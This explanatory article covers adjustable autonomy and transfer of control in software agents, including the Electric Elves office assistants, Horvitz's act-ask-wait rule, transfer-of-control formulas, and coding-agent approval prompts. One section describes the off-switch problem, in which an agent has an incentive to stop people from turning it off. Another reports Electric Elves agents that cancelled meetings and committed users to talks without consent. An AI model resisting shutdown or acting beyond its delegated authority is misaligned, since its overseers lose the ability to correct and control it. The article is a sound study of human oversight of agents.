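# Adjustable Autonomy and Transfer of Control in Autonomous Agents, and Their Relation to the Off-Switch Problem

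## What adjustable autonomy means and where the research came from

An agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses actions to pursue a goal, has adjustable autonomy if the share of decisions it makes by itself can change while it runs. Research under the name "adjustable autonomy" developed in the late 1990s among people who wrote software for spacecraft, refineries and teams of cooperating programs. They wanted agents that could do most of their work alone but still leave some decisions to a person, and they had to work out which decisions to leave and when.

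*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes an office program that deals with colleagues' programs on behalf of its user. The example comes from a system that the researchers' group had used every day for over six months. A meeting is about to begin, and the program has to tell the others whether its user will be there. It can't be sure from her calendar and a rough idea of where she is, so it sends a question to her phone. She doesn't answer. If the program keeps waiting, it wastes her colleagues' time. If it guesses, it may cancel a meeting that she was hurrying to reach. It could postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes to gain time, but that would disrupt everyone's schedule. The article also points out that a program that has asked by email may not know whether the user has read the question, or even whether she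 knows that the decision is now hers.

When the program asks her, it transfers control, which means it gives a person the right to make one particular decision and may later take that right back. The transfer covers only that decision, so the program can go on ordering her lunch while she decides about the meeting. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003) define adjustable autonomy in terms of such transfers, as the strategies by which an agent selects whether it, its user or another agent should decide at the moment when someone must act.

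NASA used a broader definition. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) describes a system as having adjustable autonomy if it can move among many levels of autonomy while it operates, whether a human user, another system or the system itself makes the change. The term therefore covers both a person taking control from a program and a program handing over a decision. Most of the later mathematical work is about programs handing over decisions.

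### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" has caused much confusion. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two everyday meanings. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, as in the French use of *autonome* for someone who can live independently. A machine can have one without the other. People over-trust a machine when they let it run freely in a situation beyond its competence, and under-rely on it when they hold it back from work it could do well. Bradshaw and colleagues consider the early Mars rovers a case of under-reliance, because NASA feared the cost of a failure and had a sizeable team of engineers direct them in detail.

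Adjustable autonomy changes an agent's self-directedness. When the office program hands a decision to its user, it limits its freedom to match its competence on that question at that moment, but it doesn't become more capable. Bradshaw and colleagues also hold that only people bear responsibility for outcomes and decide how to delegate authority to machines. This is slightly at odds with a program that decides for itself when to consult its user, though one can reply that somebody had to give the program that latitude in the first place.

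Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, measure autonomy separately for each goal because competence and freedom both vary from task to task. They distinguish three ways others can intervene in an agent's work: changing its surroundings, changing its beliefs, and taking part in deciding how it should pursue a goal. Only the last reduces its autonomy in their primary sense. A colleague who tells the office program that the user's train is late has changed its beliefs, while a user who tells it to cancel has made the decision. Barber and Martin observe that people argue about whether a thermostat is autonomous because they have different goals in mind. A thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range by itself but has no say in what the range should be.

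### Levels of automation and mixed initiative

An older tradition ranked machines by how automated they were. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and a ten-level scale of automation is named after them. At the low end, a person does the work. Further up, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at the top it acts without regard to the person. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) still call a ten-level scale of this kind canonical in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*.

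A scale of automation levels describes how people and machine divide the work, but it contains no rule for moving from one level to another. Designers have tended to pick a level and build it in. Dorais and colleagues noted in the 1990s that many systems offered only fully automatic or fully manual control. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) includes a table of teamwork that places levels of automation under design time and adjustable autonomy under run time.

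The scale also has critics who doubt that "level" names one thing. Bradshaw and colleagues report with approval that a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop debating definitions of levels. The task force argued that a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and that each can have its own division of labour between person and computer. It blamed a misreading of Sheridan's scale as much as the scale itself. The NASA group's usage partly supports the critics. Dorais and colleagues use "level of autonomy" for how complex a command the system can execute, how many of its subsystems run automatically, when it will override manual control, and how long it runs unattended. These need not increase together, since a rover might run for a year on simple commands or carry out one very complex command under close supervision.

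Mixed-initiative systems, in which a person and a program work on a task together and either may take the lead, are more closely related to adjustable autonomy. Scerri and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the user is always available. They say mixed-initiative research assumed so, which meant the program never had to estimate the chance of a reply, and often dealt with tasks under little time pressure. Under those assumptions, the difficulty in the meeting case disappears because the user would answer. The distinction is not always clear, however, since Eric Horvitz at Microsoft presented his calendar program LookOut as a mixed-initiative interface, and Scerri and colleagues discuss it as adjustable autonomy.

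### The research groups

NASA became interested in adjustable autonomy because a Mars crew would have too little time to look after its equipment. A plan for a 600-day stay on Mars allowed each of the eight crew members one hour a day for monitoring, calibrating, maintaining and repairing equipment. In a 90-day test in a closed habitat at the Johnson Space Center, four people had needed roughly an hour and a half a day for maintenance and repair, even though engineers were on call around the clock and the habitat had only a small part of the equipment a Mars base would have. Help from Earth would also be slow, because a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to make the round trip. The machines would therefore have to run themselves for long periods.

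Dorais and colleagues considered full autonomy out of reach because they judged that no rover of the near future could obey an order to go out for ten days, find interesting samples and return safely. They also thought it simpler to design a system that can ask a person for help than one that must handle every situation alone. Their stated aim was to maximise people's ability to interact with the machines while minimising their need to do so.

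In March 1999, AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on "Agents with Adjustable Autonomy" in Palo Alto, California. It carries the names of David Musliner, who came from industrial control, and Barney Pell, who came from NASA. Musliner and Krebsbach (1999), in *Adjustable Autonomy in Procedural Control for Refineries*, described a system that Honeywell was developing to help oil refinery operators in abnormal situations. Another group worked on a robotic wheelchair that, in a crowd, would stop or turn against its driver's wishes. The driver usually had to disable its safety features temporarily to overrule it, and the researchers tried out a dial that set the chair's autonomy by degrees.

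Suzanne Barber's group at the University of Texas studied how control should move among agents, largely without people involved. *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) demonstrated the idea on naval radars, which interfere with one another when ships sail close together and use similar frequencies. A person with a rule-based program could need hours or days to find a good set of frequencies, and by then the ships had usually moved. Each of Barber's agents therefore chose, for each goal, whether to obey another agent's orders, plan jointly with a group, or plan alone and perhaps give orders itself. When planning jointly, every agent proposed frequencies for the whole group and estimated the remaining interference, and all adopted the proposal with the lowest estimate. In related work, the group had agents allocate votes among themselves, so that an agent's autonomy over a decision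 was its share of the votes.

Horvitz worked on a smaller problem at Microsoft, where a program called LookOut might help a single user with the calendar. LookOut could act, refrain, or open a dialogue with the user, and it chose by comparing the expected benefit of each. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California studied the same kind of problem across a whole office, in a project called Electric Elves. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000), an early report, covers a two-week trial with five people whose programs learned from experience how to handle a meeting when the user was running late. One user's program made no more errors after ten meetings, and that user let it act entirely by itself. A second user reacted differently from one meeting to the next, the program kept making mistakes, and this user gave it no autonomy. The data include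 only twenty decisions for the first user and ten for the second, but they suggest why a designer could not fix one setting for everybody.

Bradshaw's group, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), came to the subject through the study of teamwork and grew wary of the idea that tasks just pass back and forth between people and machines. The group argues that automating part of a job creates new dependencies between the people and the machine, which somebody has to manage. A machine that cannot report to its operators what it is doing, or that fails to respond to direction when something goes wrong, is a poor team member however capable it is.

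The meeting example has since reappeared in work by Mirsky and colleagues, written in 2026 for researchers on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. They imagine an assistant built on a large language model with access to its user's calendar and email. Perhaps it may move a routine appointment without asking but should not cancel an important meeting. They write that deciding when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control involves established problems in adjustable autonomy.

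### Expected utility and the Markov decision process

Most of this work relies on two ideas from decision theory. The first is expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose that a correct announcement about the meeting is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −20, and the program estimates an 80 percent chance that its user will attend. Announcing that she is coming has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Announcing that she is not coming has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14, so if the program must speak now, it should say that she is coming.

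It need not speak now, however, and the value of waiting depends on what it will do if she stays silent. A Markov decision process, or MDP, handles such chains of choices. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward (or cost) for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy names an action for every state, and the best policy satisfies

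V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the best expected total from state s onwards, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, with the sum running over all the states that might follow.

Suppose the program asks its user a question five minutes before the meeting. She has a one-half chance of replying in any five-minute period, and her reply is always right, which is worth 10. Waiting five minutes subtracts 1 before the meeting starts and 6 afterwards, when people are sitting in the room. The program must make an announcement by five minutes past the hour.

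One solves the problem from the end:

- Five minutes after the start, only the announcement is left, worth 4.
- At the start, announcing is worth 4, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 6 = 1. The program should announce.
- Five minutes before the start, announcing is worth 4, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 6. The program should wait.

The best policy is therefore to give her five minutes and then decide without her. If the chance of a reply in five minutes drops to one in ten, waiting at the outset is worth only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 3.6, and the program should announce at once. This example holds the 80 percent fixed, but a more careful model would treat her silence as evidence about whether she is coming. Scerri and colleagues chose MDPs because they represent costs and uncertainty explicitly and account for sequences of actions.

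### The off-switch problem

Later work in AI safety starts from a different worry, that an agent may have a reason to keep people from turning it off. An agent that maximises expected utility can usually do little for its goal once it is off, so it may have this incentive even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The off-switch problem is how to build an agent without that incentive. Researchers have studied it with the off-switch game, a small model in which a robot can act, switch itself off or leave the choice to a person. Corrigibility is a broader disposition to accept correction, including shutdown, without resisting or manipulating one's overseers. In the meeting case, the program takes a decision back because a person is silent, whereas in the off-switch problem a person wants to take control back and the agent might prevent it. For Mars, Dorais and colleagues wanted both a crew able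 to disable automatic control and a rover able to override a harmful command. These two powers can conflict when the crew and the rover disagree about what counts as harm.

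## One-shot rules for asking a person, and how they failed in an office

Early designs for adjustable autonomy mostly gave the agent a single choice: decide by itself, or hand the decision to a person and wait. Scerri and colleagues call this a one-shot transfer of control, because the agent commits once and has no plan for a person who never replies. The designs differed in the test the agent applied before choosing.

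### Four tests for handing over a decision

Scerri and colleagues identify four such tests in work from the 1990s. Gunderson and Martin (1999) had the agent give up control whenever its uncertainty was high. Dorais and colleagues wanted a person to make the decision if a mistake by the agent could do significant harm. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) had a person make the decisions that the agent lacked the ability to make. Horvitz had the agent ask a person when asking had a higher expected utility than deciding alone.

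The tests give different results in an office. If a program has no idea whether its user wants soup or a sandwich, the uncertainty test makes it interrupt her about lunch. If it is 95 percent sure that she will miss a meeting with her director, the uncertainty test lets it cancel the meeting, while the harm test makes it ask her first. But the harm test makes it ask even when she is on a plane with her phone off. The ability test works best when tasks divide cleanly into those the program can do and those it can't. A program can always guess whether somebody will turn up to a meeting, but how well it guesses varies from day to day.

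Horvitz's test takes in both the chance of a mistake and its price, and he worked it out in the most detail.

### Horvitz's rule in numbers

Horvitz's example in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is LookOut, a calendar program that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier that the developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

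To act, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Acting, asking and doing nothing each have one value if the user wants this service and another if she doesn't. Let p be the probability that she wants it, and suppose the values are these, on Horvitz's scale from zero to one:

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

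Asking lowers the utility by 0.2 in either case, because it takes her a moment to answer. Opening the calendar then has an expected utility of p, asking has 0.8, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.8p. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.8, and open the calendar when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.5, for example, the expected utility is 0.8 for asking, 0.6 for doing nothing and 0.5 for opening the calendar. If the program couldn't ask, it should open the calendar when p is above about 0.56 and do nothing otherwise.

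The same arithmetic covers the harm test and the lunch case. If opening the calendar uninvited did damage, worth −3 instead of 0, acting would be worth 4p − 3, and the program should ask unless it was more than 95 percent sure. In the lunch case, if a wrong action were worth 0.9, acting would be worth at least 0.9 however uncertain the program was, so a question worth 0.8 could never be the best choice.

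Horvitz says the thresholds should change with the situation. When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted action bothers her more, so the threshold for acting should be higher. On a large screen, an unneeded window gets in the way less, so the threshold can be lower. It also drops when she is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Mutlu still taught the three regions in a 2026 course on interaction design, under the names Act, Ask and Wait.

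LookOut also had to handle users who ignored its questions. After asking, it waited longer the more likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If it detected a "hmm", it stayed a little longer. This worked because leaving a question unanswered did almost no damage: the email was still on the screen, and the user could open the calendar with a click. Withdrawing would do more damage if an office program did it while several people were waiting in a meeting room.

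### What a question costs

In the worked example, if the user is busy and the penalty for asking is 0.4 instead of 0.2, asking is worth 0.6 and is the best option only when p is between 50 and 60 percent. If the penalty is above about 0.44, the program should never ask.

Fleming and Cohen studied when a question is worth asking. Their model depends on whether the user has the knowledge the system needs, is willing to provide it, and would understand the request. A question is useful only if all three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and have probabilities of 90, 70 and 90 percent, the system gets a useful answer only 57 percent of the time. They illustrated the model with sports scheduling and gave a qualitative version for cases with too little data to estimate probabilities.

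The value of 0.8 for asking under LookOut's rule assumed that she would answer. Suppose instead that she may ignore the question, in which case the program does nothing and having asked still subtracts 0.2. At p = 50 percent, an ignored question is worth 0.4, while doing nothing from the start is worth 0.6. Asking is then worthwhile only if she is more likely than not to answer. With a 57 percent chance of an answer, asking is worth about 0.63, barely more than leaving her alone.

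Cohen and others called the burden of being asked questions "bother". In *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, Cohen, Jung and colleagues started with one agent and one user, then extended the model to several agents, with hospital emergency rooms as their application. There an agent has to consider both whether to ask people questions and whether to pass a decision to another agent. The problem gets worse with several agents, since each may judge its own question a small bother while a doctor receives a dozen of them.

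The group behind Electric Elves also weighed the burden of sending messages. *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members* (2000), by Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues, describes office programs that could reach a user through a box on her screen, a message to her handheld computer, or an email to a third person who would go and tell her. The box imposed almost no burden, but she might be away from her desk. Sending a colleague was reliable but burdensome. The program tried the box first. If she didn't acknowledge it, the program moved to another channel when the extra chance of reaching her, multiplied by the value of the message, exceeded the burden of using that channel. The group therefore already had a plan for when a user didn't acknowledge a message, but the first version of its method for handing over decisions had no plan for when a user didn't respond.

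### The Electric Elves office

Electric Elves ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June to December 2000. In their *AI Magazine* retrospective, *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) report that almost a dozen assistant agents ran continually during that period, each working for one person.

The group called each user's program, or proxy, Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could notify colleagues that its user was late, reschedule the meeting, order meals, and track its user's location and post it on a web page. It reached people through their workstations, mobile phones and Palm VII handheld computers, some of which had a GPS device attached.

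Friday proxies also took part in auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Each bid stated whether the proxy's user was capable of giving the talk and willing to give it. In one auction, a proxy bid that its user was capable but unwilling, and the job went to another researcher. Somebody also had to decide when to close the auction, because better bids might still arrive but the speaker needed time to prepare.

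The group applied adjustable autonomy to four decisions: whether a user would reach a meeting on time, whether a user was willing to take on a job, when to close an auction, and whether to order lunch and what to order. The meeting decision was the most frequent and the hardest for Friday. Its user nearly always had better information, but Friday couldn't keep interrupting her to get it.

A mistake by Friday also affected more people than a mistake by LookOut. Friday used a general model of teamwork called STEAM, which enforced the conditions for a joint activity, such as everyone arriving at a meeting at the same time. Once Friday announced that its user wasn't coming, the other proxies passed the news to their own users, who changed their plans.

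According to *Electric Elves*, the project was originally about coordination among software agents. Its designers had not expected adjustable autonomy, privacy and office social norms to be problems.

### Two decision trees and a timeout

For the first version, the group borrowed a method from CAP, a meeting scheduler that Mitchell and colleagues described in 1994. Friday learned from its user with C4.5, a program that turns past cases into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a recommendation. One tree predicted what the user would want Friday to do, such as delay the meeting by five minutes or cancel it. A second tree predicted whether she would want Friday to do it without asking her.

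The training data came from a dialogue box, which Scerri and colleagues describe in their early report. It explained the problem, listed the possible remedies, and had a check-box where the user indicated whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. The first tree used eleven attributes of the situation and the second used twelve. These attributes included the user's seniority, the time and place of the meeting, the number of attendees, and the user's current location.

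This amounts to a fifth one-shot rule, which one could call the preference test. If the user has said that she likes to be asked, the agent asks her. The test adapts to each person and saves the designer from writing rules by hand. Tambe and Pynadath's group also hoped it would avoid overwhelming people with requests to confirm trivial decisions.

The tree did well in early tests. The group took 58 real meetings from users' scheduling programs, drew 36 at random for training and tested the tree on the other 22, and did this five times. The tree usually reached 91 percent accuracy (20 of 22 meetings) in predicting whether a user would let the program decide alone. Training on more than 36 examples didn't improve accuracy. Users' answers seemed inconsistent for meetings of middling importance, and Tambe and colleagues couldn't tell whether users really were inconsistent or the attributes left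 out something that mattered to them.

This kind of accuracy weights all mistakes equally. A needless question about a routine meeting lowers the score as much as leaving the program free to cancel an important one. In Horvitz's terms, the tree had probabilities but no utilities.

The method had another weakness that the tests couldn't show. When the second tree assigned a decision to the user, Friday asked her and waited indefinitely for an answer. If she was stuck in traffic and didn't reply, her colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room because her Friday had nothing to tell them. The training data probably helped to hide this weakness. Friday learned by asking its user what she preferred, so its examples came from occasions when she had answered. They showed which decisions she liked to make, but not what Friday should do when she didn't answer.

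The group added a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. Performance improved, and the group began using the system around the clock.

### Four failures

Scerri and colleagues report four dramatic failures of this version.

Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had generalised too far from its training examples, and its method didn't account for this cancellation being worse than most. Suppose Friday estimated a 90 percent chance that Tambe wasn't coming, and a correct cancellation was worth 10. If a wrong one loses 20, as it might among close colleagues, cancelling has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If a wrong one loses 200, the expected utility is −11. A decision tree trained only to match past choices treats the two meetings alike, unless its training data includes enough meetings with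 directors to distinguish them.

Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. It had left the decision to Pynadath, but he did not answer within five minutes, and the time limit forced Friday to choose by itself. The limit gave the decision back to the program in just those cases where the program had learned that it should not decide, and Friday knew no more than it had five minutes earlier. Scerri and colleagues conclude that Friday should have taken a less disruptive step, such as postponing the meeting a little, to give Pynadath more time to reply.

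Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It had correctly learned the rule it was applying. A five-minute delay is often sensible when somebody is running late, but five minutes later the situation looks much the same, so the rule produces another delay. Friday did not account for the nuisance to the other people, who had to change their plans with every announcement. A program that looked ahead would have calculated that one long postponement was less disruptive than dozens of short ones.

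Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had again generalised from a few examples, and it acted when the time limit ran out. A program can often work out from records whether somebody can give a talk, but willingness is harder to infer. Tambe and colleagues had foreseen this problem, writing that a proxy might commit its user to lead a discussion because the user was proficient in the subject, even though the user might not want it to.

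Time limits therefore contributed to the failures with the research meeting and the presentation, and overgeneralising to those with the director's meeting and the presentation. The 50 delays had a different cause, since no single delay was clearly wrong.

These failures may discredit one-shot rules, or they may only show that the learning program had too little data. Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might in theory have learned to balance all the costs and handle the special cases, but they think it would have needed a very large number of examples. That seems right for an office, where a person meets the division director only occasionally and few mistakes are acceptable while the program learns how important such a meeting is. But the evidence is only four anecdotes from people who went on to propose an alternative, and they don't say how many decisions the system got right in the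 same period.

The version with the time limit was no longer strictly one-shot, because Friday asked, waited and then took the decision back. But it used the same order of steps and the same five-minute limit for a lunch order and for a meeting with the director. The group's replacement could also take a decision back, but it calculated when to do so from the harm involved.

### The entry in the AI Incident Database

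Electric Elves is Incident 44 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The entry, *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms*, is based on a single report, the 2008 retrospective. According to the entry's description, the assistants violated their users' privacy and could not respect office norms. The entry does not mention the cancelled meetings or the time limit.

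The entry's main date is July 2008, about when the retrospective came out, although one of its classifications gives June 2000, when the system started. Another classification rates the system's autonomy as "medium", which the database defines as the system generating a decision and a human overseeing the resulting action. This doesn't fit the research meeting or the presentation, where Friday acted because nobody had responded. Anyone searching the database for agents that acted when their overseer didn't respond could easily miss one of the earliest documented cases.

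### Approval prompts in current agents

Most people who use AI agents today know the one-shot rule as an approval prompt. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". This is close to the harm test of Dorais and colleagues. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long had a stricter default. The user had to approve every file change and every terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026).

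That default caused a milder form of Electric Elves' first problem. Anthropic acknowledged that a user couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would keep stopping for approval. Programmers could instead switch off all the prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called that unsafe in most situations. Neither setting took account of what a particular command might do.

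The prompts also brought a problem that hardly appears in the Electric Elves reports. Friday's users often failed to answer, whereas Claude Code's users do answer but almost always say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of prompts. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of a problem, since most commands are probably safe and deserve approval. Anthropic's results from a test with dangerous commands are stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, a website for software developers, human testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

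Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify changing it. Since August, the classifier has screened Claude Code's actions by default on most individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers have to turn it on. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is what one would expect if every question uses up some of the user's attention. The models of bother measure how much an interruption burdens the person at that moment. These figures suggest that each prompt also makes the answer to the next one less reliable. A rule that weighs each question separately ignores this effect and so will ask too often.

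A time limit would not help with this, because the person answers promptly but the answer carries little information. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that an approval prompt can make people appear to supervise an agent without giving them the means to do so. To step in usefully, people need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. But the agent loses much of its value if they have to check every action, so Passi and Singh would have designers choose the points at which it stops for a person.

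Anthropic's data hint at where those points might be. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that programmers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, since a single command is often the obvious next step in work the user has already approved.

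## Transfer-of-control strategies: the mathematical model

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed five-minute limit in Electric Elves with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. At each step, the agent either gives somebody the right to make the decision or changes what the team expects, for example by postponing a meeting to gain time. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control decides. The mathematical model gives the expected utility of any such sequence, so an agent can compare strategies before it asks anyone for a decision.

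### The problem and its notation

Scerri and colleagues describe a problem by six items, ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩. Two decisions from the office show what they stand for:

| Symbol | Meaning | Attending a meeting | Choosing a speaker by auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the agent | the user's program, Friday | the auctioneer program |
| α | the joint activity | everyone attends the meeting | the group holds a research meeting |
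| ρ | the agent's role | getting its user there at the scheduled time | running the auction |
| ≍ | the coordination constraints | people arrive at the same time | the speaker has time to prepare |
| d | the decision | will the user attend? | close the auction or wait for more bids? |
| E | those able to decide | the user, Friday | the team leader, the program |

The people and programs in E need not belong to the team, and the agent has no guarantee of when they will answer or how good their answers will be. The agent must choose the steps that maximise the team's expected utility.

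In strategy notation, A means the agent decides, H means the human user has control, and D means a coordination change, such as postponing the activity. H(5)A gives the user control for up to five minutes, after which the agent decides. In ADAH, the agent first tries to decide by itself. If it can't decide in time, perhaps because its processor is busy with more urgent work, it postpones the activity, tries again, and finally asks the user and waits. A strategy written without numbers, such as HA, uses whatever times give the highest expected utility.

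The one-shot rules are the shortest strategies, A and H, and Friday's time limit turned H into H(5)A. The full set of strategies is

S = (E × ℝ)((E × ℝ) + D)*

where E × ℝ means giving some member of E control for some length of time. The asterisk allows any number of further steps, each of them another handover or a coordination change. With two possible deciders and one kind of coordination change, this already allows 54 sequences of four steps, before one considers their timing. It doesn't allow the agent to ask two people at once, which the office had no need for.

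### Four quantities

To calculate a strategy's expected utility, the agent needs to know four things.

Decision quality, Q(t), is the expected value of the decision that a person or program would make at time t. It depends on how often they are right and how much damage their mistakes do. In the earlier meeting example, the program's quality was 4 and its user's was 10. Quality can change over time. Ten minutes before a meeting, for example, a user knows better than she did the day before whether she will get there.

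The response probability, P(t), describes when the person is likely to answer. It is a probability density, so its integral over the first ten minutes is the chance of an answer within ten minutes.

The wait cost, W(t), is what the team has lost if the decision is still open at time t. Scerri and colleagues assume that it never falls and stops growing at some deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.

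A coordination change has a value, the amount of time it gains, and a cost, which the team incurs immediately. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the wait cost drops back to the low level it has 15 minutes before a meeting.

The expected utilities of the three simplest strategies are then

EU(A) = Q_A(0) − W(0)

EU(H) = ∫₀^∞ P(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt

EU(H(T)A) = ∫₀^T P(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [∫_T^∞ P(t) dt] · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

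If the agent decides at once, the team gets the quality of the agent's decision with almost no wait cost. If the user keeps control, the expected value is the quality of her answer minus the wait cost up to the moment she answers, averaged over all the moments at which she might answer. For H(T)A, the average runs only up to time T. The formula then adds the probability that she hasn't answered by T, multiplied by the value of the agent's decision at that point. The formulas assume that the agent decides instantly once it has control.

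Horvitz's choice between acting and asking is a special case of this model, in which the user is certain to answer and waiting carries no penalty. Scerri and colleagues show that the better option can change once a penalty for waiting starts to accumulate.

### A worked example

Suppose the user's quality is 10 and the agent's is 4, and both stay constant. Her response time is exponentially distributed with rate p = 0.2 per minute, so she takes five minutes on average. This distribution is memoryless, so her chance of answering in the next minute is the same however long she has been silent.

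Suppose first that the wait cost is linear, at 0.5 per minute. Strategy A has an expected utility of 4, and strategy H has 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Under H(5)A, the probability that she answers in time is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent, so the average decision quality is 0.632 × 10 + 0.368 × 4 = 7.79. The team waits 3.16 minutes on average, for a wait cost of 1.58, so the expected utility is about 6.2. Strategy H is therefore the best of the three, and the agent should leave her in control and keep waiting.

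If the wait cost is instead exp(0.3t) − 1, it reaches 0.35 after one minute, 3.5 after five, 19 after ten and 402 after twenty. Strategy A still gives 4, and H(5)A gives about 5.85. But if the costs have no deadline, the expected utility of H falls without bound. The cost grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a minute, while the chance that she is still silent shrinks at only 20 percent a minute, so rare long silences dominate the average.

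| The agent takes over after | Linear wait cost | Exponential wait cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (strategy A) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 minute | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| 4.6 minutes | 6.11 | 5.86 |
| 5 minutes | 6.21 | 5.85 |
| 10 minutes | 7.03 | 4.03 |
| 20 minutes | 7.44 | −9.28 |
| never (strategy H) | 7.50 | no finite value |

With the exponential cost, it hardly matters whether the agent takes over after four and a half minutes or five. If it waits ten minutes, though, asking gains the team almost nothing, and if it waits twenty, the team would have been far better off if the agent had guessed without asking.

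### When to take control back

One can find the best moment to take over by asking what another instant of waiting would bring. The user answers at a rate of p per minute, and her answer is better than the agent's by Q_H − Q_A. Meanwhile, the wait cost grows at a rate of W′(t). The agent should wait as long as the expected gain is larger than the cost, and take over at the time T when

p × (Q_H − Q_A) = W′(T)

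In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The linear wait cost grows at 0.5 per minute, which never equals 1.2, so the agent waits indefinitely. The exponential cost grows at 0.3 × exp(0.3t), which starts at 0.3 and reaches 1.2 after about 4.6 minutes.

This explains why a fixed limit of five minutes did badly. That limit is close to right for the example, but only by luck. If the agent might wrongly cancel a meeting with the director, its decision quality might be −20 instead of 4, and with the same exponential cost it should give the user about ten minutes. If its decision quality is 9, as it might be for a lunch order, it should not ask her at all. It also should not ask if its decision quality is 4 but she has only a handheld computer and takes an average of an hour to answer.

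Under Scerri and colleagues' first lemma, the agent should take control back if, at some point, the expected cost of waiting for the user from then on is greater than the difference in quality between her decision and its own. Under the linear cost, the expected cost of further waiting is always 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the difference in quality is 6, so the agent never takes over. More generally, if costs don't accelerate and the user's chance of answering stays constant, an agent that was right to give her control should leave it with her for good. This may be unexpected, since Scerri and colleagues criticize one-shot rules. Strategy H can be best even if the total cost of waiting could become very large.

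The deadline matters as much as the shape of the cost curve. Suppose the exponential cost stops growing after eight minutes because the other people give up and leave. Strategy H is then worth 6.3, more than the 5.86 from taking over at 4.6 minutes, because waiting past the deadline adds no further cost and the agent can still get the right answer. If the cost keeps growing for ten minutes, H is worth only 4.8 and the agent should take over. The two strategies are equally good if the deadline is at about 8.7 minutes. These values assume that her answer is still worth 10 after everyone has left. The model also allows a more realistic quality function that falls at that point.

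For the office, Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes when the user was at her workstation, an hour when Friday had to reach her on a handheld computer, and two days when it asked whether she would give a talk. They judged Friday's decisions to be sometimes about as good as the user's and sometimes worse by a factor of ten. With exponential wait costs, a small meeting and a user in her office, the expected utility was 14.8 for A, 41.9 for HA and −277 for H. If she was away from the department, it fell to 31.4 for HA and about −60 million for H. For a large meeting at which an absent user would only have listened, it was 14.6 for both A and HA, so there was no benefit in asking her.

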